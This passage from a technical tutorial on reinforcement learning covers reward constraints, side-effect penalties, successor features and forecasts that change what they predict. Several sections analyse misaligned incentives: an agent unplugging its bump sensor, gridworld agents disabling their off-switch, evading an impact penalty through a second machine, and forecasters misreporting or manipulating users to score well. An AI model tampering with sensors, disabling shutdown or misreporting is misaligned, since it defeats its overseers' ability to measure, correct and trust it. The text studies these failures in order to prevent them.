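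A common way to learn such a policy is to use a Lagrangian method. The agent maximises $\text{dust}-\mu\times\text{bumps}$, where $\mu$ is the penalty for each bump. The training procedure raises $\mu$ when bumps are over the limit and lowers it when they are under.

The robot's critical penalty is 2 per bump, where slow and fast driving are both worth 10. Below that it does best by always driving fast, and above it by always driving slowly, so no fixed penalty makes it drive fast exactly 40 per cent of the time. If it always takes the better action at the current penalty, the penalty rises in proportion to $5-2=3$ while it drives fast and falls in proportion to 2 while it drives slowly, so it spends 40 per cent of its training driving fast. Its average number of bumps over training then meets the cap, but the policy at any given moment is either 3 bumps over the cap or 2 under it. A designer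 who stops training and keeps the latest policy could end up with either.

Larger systems have the same difficulty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for violating a constraint, tends to oscillate and overshoot, causing constraint violations during training. They reduced this by adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, the kind engineers use for thermostats. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still found oscillations with the standard method. Performance was very sensitive to the multiplier, and the PID controller helped only with careful tuning, but automatic adjustment could match the best fixed multiplier and sometimes beat it.

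Ceilings can still make a large difference. *SafeVLA* (2025) applied constrained learning to robot models that take images and written instructions. It reduced the total cost of safety violations by about 84 per cent compared with the previous best method, without lowering task success. Some violations remained, so a designer who needs a strict limit would want another safeguard.

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling limits only the average return. The robot that drives fast 40 per cent of the time has an expected bump return of 2, but individual returns typically differ from that by about 0.9, so many exceed the ceiling. A robot that chose once at the start, with a 40 per cent chance of driving fast for ever, would satisfy the same constraint, even though its expected bump return would be 5 whenever it chose fast. If every run has to stay under a limit, the designer needs a constraint on individual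 runs.

A ceiling can also give the agent a reason to influence the signal. If the robot unplugged its bump sensor, the measured bumps would drop to 0 and it could drive fast all the time, raising its dust return from 14 to 20. Unplugging the sensor would be worthwhile if the act itself reduced its dust return by less than 6. With a ceiling of 6 instead of 2, the robot could already drive fast all the time, so the ceiling would give it no reason to unplug the sensor.

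Reversing the sign of the signal leads to the same conclusion. If each bump counted as −1, the return for "always fast" would be −5, well under the cap of 2, and the robot would switch to driving fast all the time. Its goal includes keeping the measured number under 2, but not making bumps as rare as possible.

### Attainable utility preservation

To set a ceiling, the designer has to know which signal to limit. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty for side effects that nobody has listed in advance. It discourages the agent from changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. The idea is that breaking things, or gaining a lot of power, would change the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. The agent maximises

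$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Here $q_i(s,a)$ is the largest return of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could obtain after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(s)$ adjusts for the size of the auxiliary returns and can be, for example, the sum of $q_i(s,\varnothing)$ over all $i$. The agent learns how to maximise each auxiliary reward, but it does not follow the policies that would do so.

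Suppose the cleaning robot can also wait, and its only auxiliary reward is for bumps. If it waits one step and then rams the furniture for ever, its bump return is $0.9\times10=9$. Unplugging the bump sensor instead would reduce the largest bump return it can get to 0, a change of 9. Doubling the sensor's readings would raise that return to 18, also a change of 9. Driving fast for one step would change it by only 0.5. The penalty therefore encourages the robot to keep its ability to register bumps without encouraging it to bump into things.

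Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. In three of them, an agent without the penalty pushed a crate into a corner where it was stuck for good, ran into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The other two tested whether the penalty would cause new problems, such as the agent putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to cancel out the rescue. The full method avoided the side effects in all five. A version that penalised only losses of ability still disabled the off-switch, because staying switched on increased what the agent could achieve.

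*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task. This is encouraging, though the worlds are far simpler than a house or a factory.

One objection is that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving a car on a motorway can't just let go of the controls. The designer could instead compare actions with a safer default, such as braking gently to a halt, but someone then has to know a safe default for every situation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the choice of this baseline as one of the main difficulties for such penalties.

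The weight on the penalty also has to be chosen. If it is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent begins to do useful work. This is sensible if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour as the weight falls, which seems plausible for many tasks but is not guaranteed.

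The researcher Stuart Armstrong raises a more fundamental objection. The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might build a second machine to do its work. If that machine kept the first agent's abilities close to what they would otherwise have been, the penalty could stay small while the world changed a great deal. Turner replies that the aim of stopping an agent from gaining power is separate from the formula, and suggests penalising gains in the agent's ability to pursue its main reward. This deals with some ways of gaining power, but the penalty still measures the first agent's abilities, so the second machine remains a problem.

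The penalty also depends on learned estimates, which can be wrong. If the robot's features don't show whether the bump sensor is connected, its estimate of the attainable bump return stays at 9 after the robot unplugs the sensor, so the penalty is 0. An agent that maximises the penalised reward will favour harmful actions that yield high reward and whose effects its auxiliary estimates miss. A designer should therefore test those estimates on the side effects that would do the most damage, including damage to the sensors.

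## Choosing or changing the goal after the predictions are learned

An agent with a bump ceiling or a side-effect penalty has its goal from the start of training. A designer can also let the agent learn its predictions first and choose the reward later, as a weighted mix of the predicted signals. Any signal with a nonzero weight then becomes part of the goal, and the rest are only predicted.

### Successor features

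Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of cumulants, $R=\sum_i w_i C_i$. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its predictions:

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\sum_i w_i\,C_{i,t+k+1}\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k C_{i,t+k+1}\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Both expectations start from state $s$ and action $a$. The derivation only changes the order of the sums, which is allowed because expectation is linear. Each $\psi_i^\pi$ is an ordinary GVF, but all of them must share one policy and one discount, so predictions for the next second and the next minute cannot go into the same sum.

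*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls these predictions successor features. They extend Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993), in which an agent predicts how often it will visit each state.

Let the cleaning robot's reward be dust minus $w$ times bumps. From the predicted dust and bump returns, "always fast" has a value of $20-5w$, "always slow" has a value of 10 and "always ram" has a value of $-10w$. With $w=1$, driving fast is best, with a value of 15. If the owner buys an antique cabinet and raises $w$ to 3, the value of driving fast falls to 5, so the robot should drive slowly. The best policy changes at $w=2$, the same critical penalty as under the bump ceiling. When $w$ changes, the robot can recalculate these values from the returns it has already learned to predict.

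A robot that had stored only the total of 15 for "always fast" would have to lower that estimate to 5 through further learning. With a step size of 0.1, it would need about 69 more fast steps, on average, before the estimate fell below 10.

If the owner cannot state the new weights, the robot can work them out from a few rewards by ordinary regression. If a slow step with one unit of dust brings a reward of 1, and a fast step with two units and one bump brings −1, the weight on dust is 1 and $w$ is 3. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes the same goods while their prices change. The predictions of what each production plan yields stay valid, and only the prices need updating.

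The method fails if the reward depends on something the agent has not predicted. If the owner wants a quiet robot, no weighting of dust and bumps will express that exactly. The agent can add a prediction of noise, but it has to learn that prediction first. Ollivier (2025) asks in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* which cumulants are best when the designer doesn't know the future rewards, which may include rewards that no weighting of the cumulants can reproduce.

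The predictions also depend on the environment in which the agent learned them. In the crowded room, where driving fast brings 12 bumps instead of 5, the robot should switch at $w=0.83$. With $w=1$, a robot using its old predictions would value driving fast at 15 when it is worth 8. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) derives a bound on the loss when both the reward and the environment change. The bound grows with the size of each change, and part of it remains even if every prediction was exact for the environment where the agent learned it.

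### Generalised policy improvement

The robot above compared whole policies. An agent with several known policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ can do better by comparing them again at every step:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_j\,\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

In generalised policy improvement (GPI), the agent estimates the return from taking each action and then following each known policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues proved that if the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every known policy in every state. If the estimates are off by up to $\epsilon$, it can fall short of the best known policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

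The guarantee covers only how the new policy compares with the known ones, and the best possible policy may be better than all of them. Suppose the robot starts in a hall with three passages. One leads to a kitchen with 10 crumbs, one to a bedroom with 10 hairs, and one to a living room with 6 of each. Entering a passage takes one step, entering the room takes another, and the task ends when the robot has collected what is in the room. The robot has learned one policy for collecting crumbs and another for collecting hair, but the owner now wants both, weighted equally.

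The best plan is to go to the living room, which is worth $0.9\times12=10.8$. But the robot would turn back from the living-room passage if it followed either known policy, because under the goal each was learned for, 10 crumbs or 10 hairs a little later are worth more than 6 now. The robot therefore values the first step towards the living room at only $0.9^3\times10=7.3$, compared with 9 for the kitchen or the bedroom. It goes to one of those and never finds the better plan. If it had started in the living-room passage, it would have gone into the living room.

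Barreto and colleagues also give a bound on the loss relative to the best policy. The bound shrinks as the new weights get closer to weights for which the agent already has a good policy, which supports building a library of policies for a range of goals. The bound can be very loose, though. For the crumbs and hair, it is 200, in a house where no plan can earn more than 10.8 from the start.

Their first experiment used a simulated world of four rooms with three kinds of object. The agent faced 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each, and the rewards for the objects changed with each task. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning.

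In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets and also got better at reaching eight others. Its cumulants were based on the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already supplied the signals it needed to reach the other eight. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that the cumulants cannot reproduce exactly.

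### Playing chords

*The Option Keyboard* treats each learned skill as a piano key and a weighted sum of the skills' cumulants as a chord. If one cumulant rewards walking and another rewards grasping, adding them produces walking while grasping, and subtracting the second from the first produces walking with empty hands. A second learner, the player, chooses a chord, follows it for a while and then chooses another. Each chord is a temporary goal, and because the player maximises the main reward, it chooses chords that have led to more of that reward in the past.

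In one test, an agent had to keep two nutrients within healthy limits by eating three kinds of food. It could seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient, which gave eight useful combinations of two skills. In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot chased a moving target using skills for walking in three directions. Agents that could combine these skills did clearly better than one that could only use them one at a time. Having more combinations to choose from slowed learning but improved final performance.

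The agents combined cumulants and then evaluated each known policy on the combination. Adding up the best value for each cumulant instead can give too high a total, because those values depend on different later actions. In the house, the first step towards the kitchen is worth 9 for crumbs and 7.3 for hair, since the robot could still turn back for the hair. The total of 16.3 is more than any plan can earn, because the robot can't do both. A method that added values in this way did worse on the moving-target task.

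A designer who wants the best policy for every weighting can store enough policies to cover all of them. In the house, adding a policy for the living room would be enough for all non-negative weights. But the number of policies needed often grows exponentially with the number of cumulants, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. Their method learns fewer policies and a player that can change the weights from state to state. They prove that this is enough to act optimally for every weighting, and in their experiments its advantage over GPI-based methods grew with the number of cumulants. The player needs extra training, so the agent does some of the work for new goals in advance.

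### Training without a reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning takes the separation further. The agent trains without knowing its task, receives a reward function at test time and acts on it without further training. Instead of predicting a few chosen cumulants, it predicts which states it will visit. With a finite number of states, let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. For a reward that depends on the state reached, the value is

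$$q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

*CrossBFM* (2026), which transfers learned behaviour between humanoid robots with different bodies, describes this as separating "how the policy moves" from how much reward it gains.

A humanoid has far too many possible states for a table. A common solution, the forward-backward method, gives each state $s'$ a short list of numbers $B(s')$ and summarises the future after each action in another list, $F(s,a,z)$. The two lists multiply to give the visits, $M\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$, where $\rho$ is how common each state is in the training data. The task vector $z$ identifies both a reward and the policy meant to maximise it. Substituting this into the formula for the value gives

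$$q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')$$

The sum on the right is the task vector for the reward $r$. To set a task, the designer samples states, scores each one with the new reward and averages their $B$ lists using the scores as weights. The agent then follows the policy for that vector.

"Without a reward" is slightly misleading, because the agent learns to maximise a whole family of artificial rewards during training. It draws task vectors $z$ at random and learns, for each one, the policy that chooses the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The designer's later choice determines which of these policies the agent follows, but the network retains the others.

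### Humanoids that take a reward as an instruction

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo this way. The forward-backward method alone can collapse to a few useless policies when its data are poor, so they added a term that favours movements like those in about 29 hours of recorded human motion. They tested the humanoid on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 new motions to imitate. The table shows its scores as percentages of those of the best specialist model, which was trained separately on each task.

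| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising a given reward | 61 | 72 |
| Staying close to a target pose | 69 | 84 |
| Reaching a target pose | 48 | 67 |
| Tracking a new motion | 88 | 89 |

The smaller model took about 12 seconds to score the sample states, find the task vector and act for 300 steps. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18 per cent more reward but took at least half an hour per episode.

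Reward alone did not capture everything people wanted from these movements. Fifty human judges found that the smaller general model and the specialist completed the requested reward tasks about equally often, although the specialist earned more reward. They judged the general model's movements more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialist's in 4 per cent. The general model's recorded motions had supplied human-like qualities that the rewards did not specify.

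*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1. Using one trained model, the robot sat, crouched, walked at a requested speed and raised its arms when given simple reward functions. Adding the reward for walking backwards to the reward for raising an arm made it do both. It could also imitate motions and move to target poses. The real-world tests were demonstrations on selected tasks, so they give little idea of how often the robot would fail.

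Preparing the model for a real robot reduced its performance in simulation by 26 per cent on reward tasks, 11 per cent on poses and 2 per cent on tracking. Li and colleagues suspect that the drop on reward tasks came partly from how the task vector is computed from the reward. The vector depends on which states are sampled, and for one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few attempts performed very badly. A designer can check for this by computing the vector several times and comparing the resulting behaviour in simulation.

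The reward a designer chooses at test time is only part of this robot's goal. Whatever the task vector, training favours human-like movement and penalises undesirable behaviour such as pushing joints to their limits. These preferences shape every policy and remain when the reward changes, which helps protect the hardware.

### Where zero-shot methods fall short

Zero-shot agents depend heavily on their training data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions missing from small or uniform datasets. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the data for one maze, the standard agent failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowered the values of unseen actions reached both. Noisy observations could also make the agent mistake its state, its task or both. Giving it a memory of earlier observations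 helped.

Further training does not always repair a poor model. When Jeen fine-tuned whole networks, the results were no better than training new ones. Searching for a better task vector while keeping the network fixed seems more promising. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) cites gains of 10 to 40 per cent from this approach, and proposes a simpler way to learn the state features. Li and colleagues used such a search when they attached a 4-kilogram weight to their robot's torso. The robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds using the original vector, but stood for more than fifteen using the adjusted one.

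Some goals still can't be achieved because no reward function singles out the right policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy is to act at random and the standard method may not find it. The cleaning robot with a limit on bumps had a similar problem, since no fixed penalty could single out the right mixture of slow and fast driving.

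Current humanoid models also mainly represent the humanoid's own body. Meta Motivo cannot navigate a room or handle objects, and it performs poorly on movements unlike those in its recordings, such as movements on the ground. *OMG* (2026) describes such models as mainly producing basic movements, and adds a separate system that turns speech, music or human motion into movements for the robot to follow. *BeJEPA* (2026) uses successor features to reach target poses. Its agent can first move further from the target if the predicted later movements bring it closer.

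### Byrnes's proposal

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a related design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes expects an AGI's reward to be a sum of many parts, such as one for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. Ordinary training adds these parts together before the agent learns from them.

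Byrnes would keep the components of the reward separate in the value function. The network has one value output for each component, and TD learning updates each output from its own part of the reward. The agent adds the outputs together when it compares options. Policy learning stays the same and uses the total error. If the estimates are accurate, the agent behaves as it would with a single value.

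One aim of keeping a separate value for each part of the reward is to see why the agent values an option. A plan to help its operators and a plan to sabotage their controls could both have a high total value, but the separate values would show which part of the reward the agent expects to gain. The other aim is to change the agent's motivation at once. If the designers regret including a component, they can leave it out of the sum instead of waiting for the agent to unlearn its effects. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, which has to work immediately.

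Byrnes concedes that habits would survive the change, because the policy is still the old one. In Byrnes's example, a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired might still start telling a joke out of habit, but would find the idea unappealing after considering it. Byrnes thinks this is good enough for safety, because the dangerous plans would be new and clever, and forming them would involve consulting the values.

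That depends on how the agent chooses actions. Suppose the robot normally drives fast and the owner raises the bump penalty from 1 to 3. The total value of driving fast immediately drops from 15 to 5. If the robot compares actions before each step, it finds that one slow step followed by fast driving is worth $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, and it slows down. If it has an actor that chooses actions without using the values, it keeps driving fast. The errors on fast steps still average zero, so the actor learns to slow down only after it happens to try a slow step. A harmful routine that needs no planning could persist in the same way.

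The predictions also assume that the agent will go on behaving as before. In the house with three rooms, a robot trained to collect both crumbs and hair goes to the living room. If the owner removes hair from the reward, the crumb predictions correctly favour the kitchen, and the robot goes there at once. A second robot is trained only on crumbs but also predicts hair. It would head for the kitchen whichever passage it entered first, so it predicts no hair for any first step. If the owner switches its reward from crumbs to hair, the hair predictions give it no reason to enter the bedroom passage.

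Reweighting one policy's predictions is therefore the same as GPI with a library of one policy. If the predictions are accurate and the agent uses them to choose its action at every step, its new behaviour is at least as good for the new reward as its old behaviour, though it may still be far from optimal.

Commenters on the post pointed to successor features as existing work on the second aim, since they also have separate values without a separate policy learner for each signal. Another commenter noted that an agent planning with a model of the world can change course immediately, because it works out each plan's new rewards. Byrnes replied that "model-based" covers many different designs. By then he believed that the brain uses something close to the proposal.

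### Separate values in practice

Researchers had already split rewards into components to speed up learning, since each component may depend on only a few features of the state. They later used this method, called reward decomposition, to explain decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows each component of an action's value as a bar. With a bump penalty of 1, the cleaning robot's bars for "always fast" would be +20 for dust and −5 for bumps, compared with +10 and 0 for "always slow". The bars show that the robot drives fast because the extra dust outweighs the bumps.

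These bars do not show when the robot expects each reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits the values by time step as well. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a chart of differences may explain little when there are many components. The bars also do not show how the agent will obtain a reward. If a robot planned to cover its bump sensor, the chart would show only a smaller bump bar.

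MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of Byrnes's design in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave SAC, a standard actor–critic method, one value output per reward component and summed the outputs to train the policy. In tests on eight simulated control tasks, the simplest version did clearly worse than ordinary SAC. Byrnes had guessed that splitting the value output this way would take a few per cent more computing and might even make learning easier.

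Two changes fixed this. SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, because it tends to overestimate. The simplest version took the lower estimate for each component separately, which made the total too low, so MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the components from whichever network had the lower total. They also used a method that reduces conflicts between the components' updates to shared weights. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

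They also found that the size of a component can be a poor guide to its effect on decisions. If the cleaning robot got an extra 3 points per step just for being switched on, this would add 30 to the value of every policy without changing how it drives. They therefore remove a component from the sum and measure its influence by how much the preferred action changes. This is a better check on an agent's current goal than the bars alone. They also used the separate values to phase in components that were discouraging exploration. This is a practical use of changing the weights, though less drastic than removing a component from a finished agent.

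Neuroscientists have applied the same idea to animals, whose interest in food and water changes with hunger and thirst. *Reward Bases* (Millidge and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights the values by its current needs. If the brain works this way, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors in predicting food and others more to errors in predicting drink. Millidge and colleagues found such differences in existing recordings, but only from one monkey.

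## How a predicted signal can become a goal by accident

The owner of the cleaning robot changes its goal deliberately by raising the penalty for bumps. A predicted signal can also become part of a goal by accident, when some part of training favours actions or forecasts because of how they affect the signal or because they make it easier to predict. The signal may not appear in the reward function, so reading the function will not always reveal the problem.

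### Rewarding an agent for learning

A robot that only drives slowly or rams the furniture never finds out how many bumps it would get from driving fast. A designer can fix this by rewarding the robot for actions that improve its predictions. This intentionally gives the robot a goal about its predictions, but the goal can have results the designer didn't expect.

The simplest reward of this kind, often called curiosity, is the size of the prediction error. Suppose the robot predicts only whether its next step will bring a bump, and ramming always brings one. Once its predictions are correct (0 for slow, 0.5 for fast and 1 for ram), the squared error is 0 on every slow or ramming step and 0.25 on every fast step. The robot therefore drives fast forever, although it has nothing left to learn. This is the noisy-television problem. An agent exploring a building for surprises may find a television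 showing random static and never leave, because it can't predict the next picture.

Rewarding learning progress should avoid this, since an agent can't get better at predicting static. But the agent can't calculate how much its error has fallen without knowing the right answers, so designers use substitutes, such as how much the prediction weights changed in the last update. With a step size of 0.1, every fast step moves the robot's estimate of 0.5 up or down by about 0.05. If the reward is the size of that change, the robot keeps being rewarded for moving the estimate back and forth. If the step size shrank as the estimate settled, the reward would fade.

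In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022) tested a weight-change reward as the only reward for an agent learning four GVFs in a T-shaped maze. Each GVF predicted the cumulant from taking the fastest route to one of four goals, and that cumulant was zero everywhere except at that goal. The cumulant was constant at two of the goals, varied widely around a fixed mean at the third, and drifted slowly and randomly at the fourth.

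Once the agent knows the two constants and the mean of the noisy goal, only visits to the drifting goal can improve its predictions. An agent that used successor features for its predictions learned to go there. An agent that learned the same predictions with an ordinary off-policy TD method kept visiting the noisy goal instead. Both agents used the same rule for the reward, so the difference in behaviour came from how well they learned the predictions. Successor features separate the route, which stays the same, from the value at the end of it. This probably stopped each noisy reading from disturbing the predictions for the whole route.

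With a suitable learner, the approach can work well. McLeod and colleagues also tried it on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. For each hill, the agent learned one GVF about reaching the top. It reached both tops far more often than an agent that moved at random, and its predictions were much more accurate.

One way to test for this kind of goal is to multiply the bump signal by ten. The weight changes from bumps would become ten times larger relative to those from dust or motor heat, and the robot would spend more time on whatever produces those changes. Reversing the sign of the signal would not expose the goal, because if each bump counted as −1, the errors and weight changes would stay the same size and the robot would drive as before. A robot with fixed features that only predicts bumps would not change its driving in either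 test.

If the robot were instead rewarded for accurate predictions, it would stop driving fast, because it can predict bumps perfectly when it drives slowly or rams things. It would be choosing events that make its forecasts accurate. A predictor that can't move can do this too, if people act on its forecasts.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability $p$ that a concert will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets when they expect a sell-out, so the true probability depends on the forecast:

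$$f(p)=0.2+0.6p$$

Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning it equals the sell-out probability that results from announcing it. Solving $p=0.2+0.6p$ gives $p=0.5$, and if the forecaster announces 0.5, half of such concerts sell out.

If the forecaster's score is the squared error, its expected value is

$$f(p)\,(1-p)^2+\big(1-f(p)\big)\,p^2=0.2+0.2\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
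|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster who always announces 0 is right four times out of five, partly because the announcement discourages buyers. Training that rewards a predictor for accuracy measured after its forecast is published therefore rewards misreporting.

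Ordinary prediction learning, including TD learning, avoids this because it treats each outcome as given and corrects only the forecast. After each concert, it moves the forecast a little towards what happened. The average movement is proportional to $f(p)-p=0.2-0.4p$, which is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so the forecast settles at 0.5. The slope of the expected squared error is also $0.2-0.4p$, but reducing the error means moving against the slope, away from 0.5. If the forecast is 0.6, learning from outcomes lowers it towards 0.5, while rewarding accuracy after publication raises it towards 1.

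A predictor that settles at 0.5 still affects the concert, since perhaps only a fifth of such concerts would sell out without a forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that designers should not try to remove this influence, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Heitzig is concerned that several forecasts may be self-consistent. In one example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The rule for choosing between them therefore determines the founder's prospects, and a capable system might learn to use that rule to get outcomes it favours.

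One could instead ask how likely the event would be if nobody saw the answer. For the concert, that might be 0.2. Heitzig objects that once someone reads the answer, it no longer describes the actual world. Here, publishing 0.2 would raise the probability to 0.32.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest asking instead how likely the event would be if the system were to announce $q$. The predictor then only has to learn the line $0.2+0.6q$, and a separate calculation can find the $q$ for which $0.2+0.6q=q$. They describe getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that a system that has always announced about 0.5 has no record of what happens after it announces 0.9.

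Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set a reader acts on, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and every value in the set must arise in this way. The system reports the smallest such set, which always exists, so it never has to choose between answers. If the concert has a 20 per cent chance of selling out without a forecast, and readers react in a suitably regular way, the system reports the range from 0.2 to 0.5. Repeated asking gives 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and eventually leads to the upper end, 0.5. For the concert, the range only makes the answer vaguer, because there was already a single self-consistent forecast. The range is more useful in the founder's case, where reporting a single number would require a choice.

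A calibration check can reveal a predictor that exploits its influence. When the concert forecaster announces 1, only 80 per cent of the concerts sell out, so its score has improved but its probabilities have become less reliable. The check would miss a system that chooses between self-consistent forecasts by their score. In Heitzig's example, the system could announce either 0.1 or 0.8 to the founder and be self-consistent, though only precariously at 0.8. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the system would choose 0.1 because its expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 at 0.8. To rule out this kind of choice, a designer has to examine how training uses the score.

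### Selection by an outer loop

A predictor's own updates may treat outcomes as given while another part of training does not. Suppose a company has two versions of the concert forecaster, one that announces 0.5 and one that needs more training and announces 0.9. If the company publishes forecasts from both and compares their accuracy, their expected errors are 0.25 and 0.218, so it keeps the version that announces 0.9. If it instead scores both on the same past concerts, half of which sold out, their errors are 0.25 and 0.41, so it keeps the version that announces 0.5.

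Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents collisions. Krueger and colleagues say that an algorithm has an incentive to cause such a change if doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the score is still calculated in the same way.

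In one of two small tests, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the correct forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. A false forecast therefore reduces accuracy now but makes the next step easier to predict.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous choice:

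| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point immediately but loses it a full point on the next step. The designers set the discount to zero, so the agent should ignore the next step and defect.

The basic learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a group of learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now failed, especially in large groups with frequent selection. A learner that happens to cooperate a lot scores well, so population-based training copies it, even though its own updates favour defecting.

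Learners failed even when selection took place after every step, so the failure did not require an outer loop that selected over longer periods. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated just before, so it is receiving the benefit when selection happens.

A discount of zero was not a reliable safeguard even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with this discount kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experiences cooperating after cooperating, which is worth 0, or defecting after defecting, worth −0.5. It sees too few of the other combinations to learn that defecting is always better at the current step.

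Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a recommender predicts what kind of article each user will click and puts one such article at the top. Seeing the article increases the user's interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the top article visit less often. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users.

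With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy rose faster and its users changed faster. A more accurate recommender might change its users more as a by-product, so recommenders need to be compared at the same accuracy. In that comparison, those trained with population-based training changed their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so we cannot infer from it how strong the effect is on a real site.

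The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next one, so the outer loop no longer favours it. In both small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although groups of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well for the news recommender. Real users also cannot be copied, so scoring versions on recorded data is often more practical.

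### Drawing the paths of influence

A designer can look for such incentives before training by drawing a causal influence diagram. Tom Everitt and colleagues developed this method, and Krueger and colleagues build on it. The diagram has a node for each variable, including the system's output and its score, and an arrow from each cause to its effect. An objective can give the system a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the output through that variable to the score.

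For the published concert forecast, there is such a path:

$$\text{forecast}\rightarrow\text{ticket sales}\rightarrow\text{outcome}\rightarrow\text{score}$$

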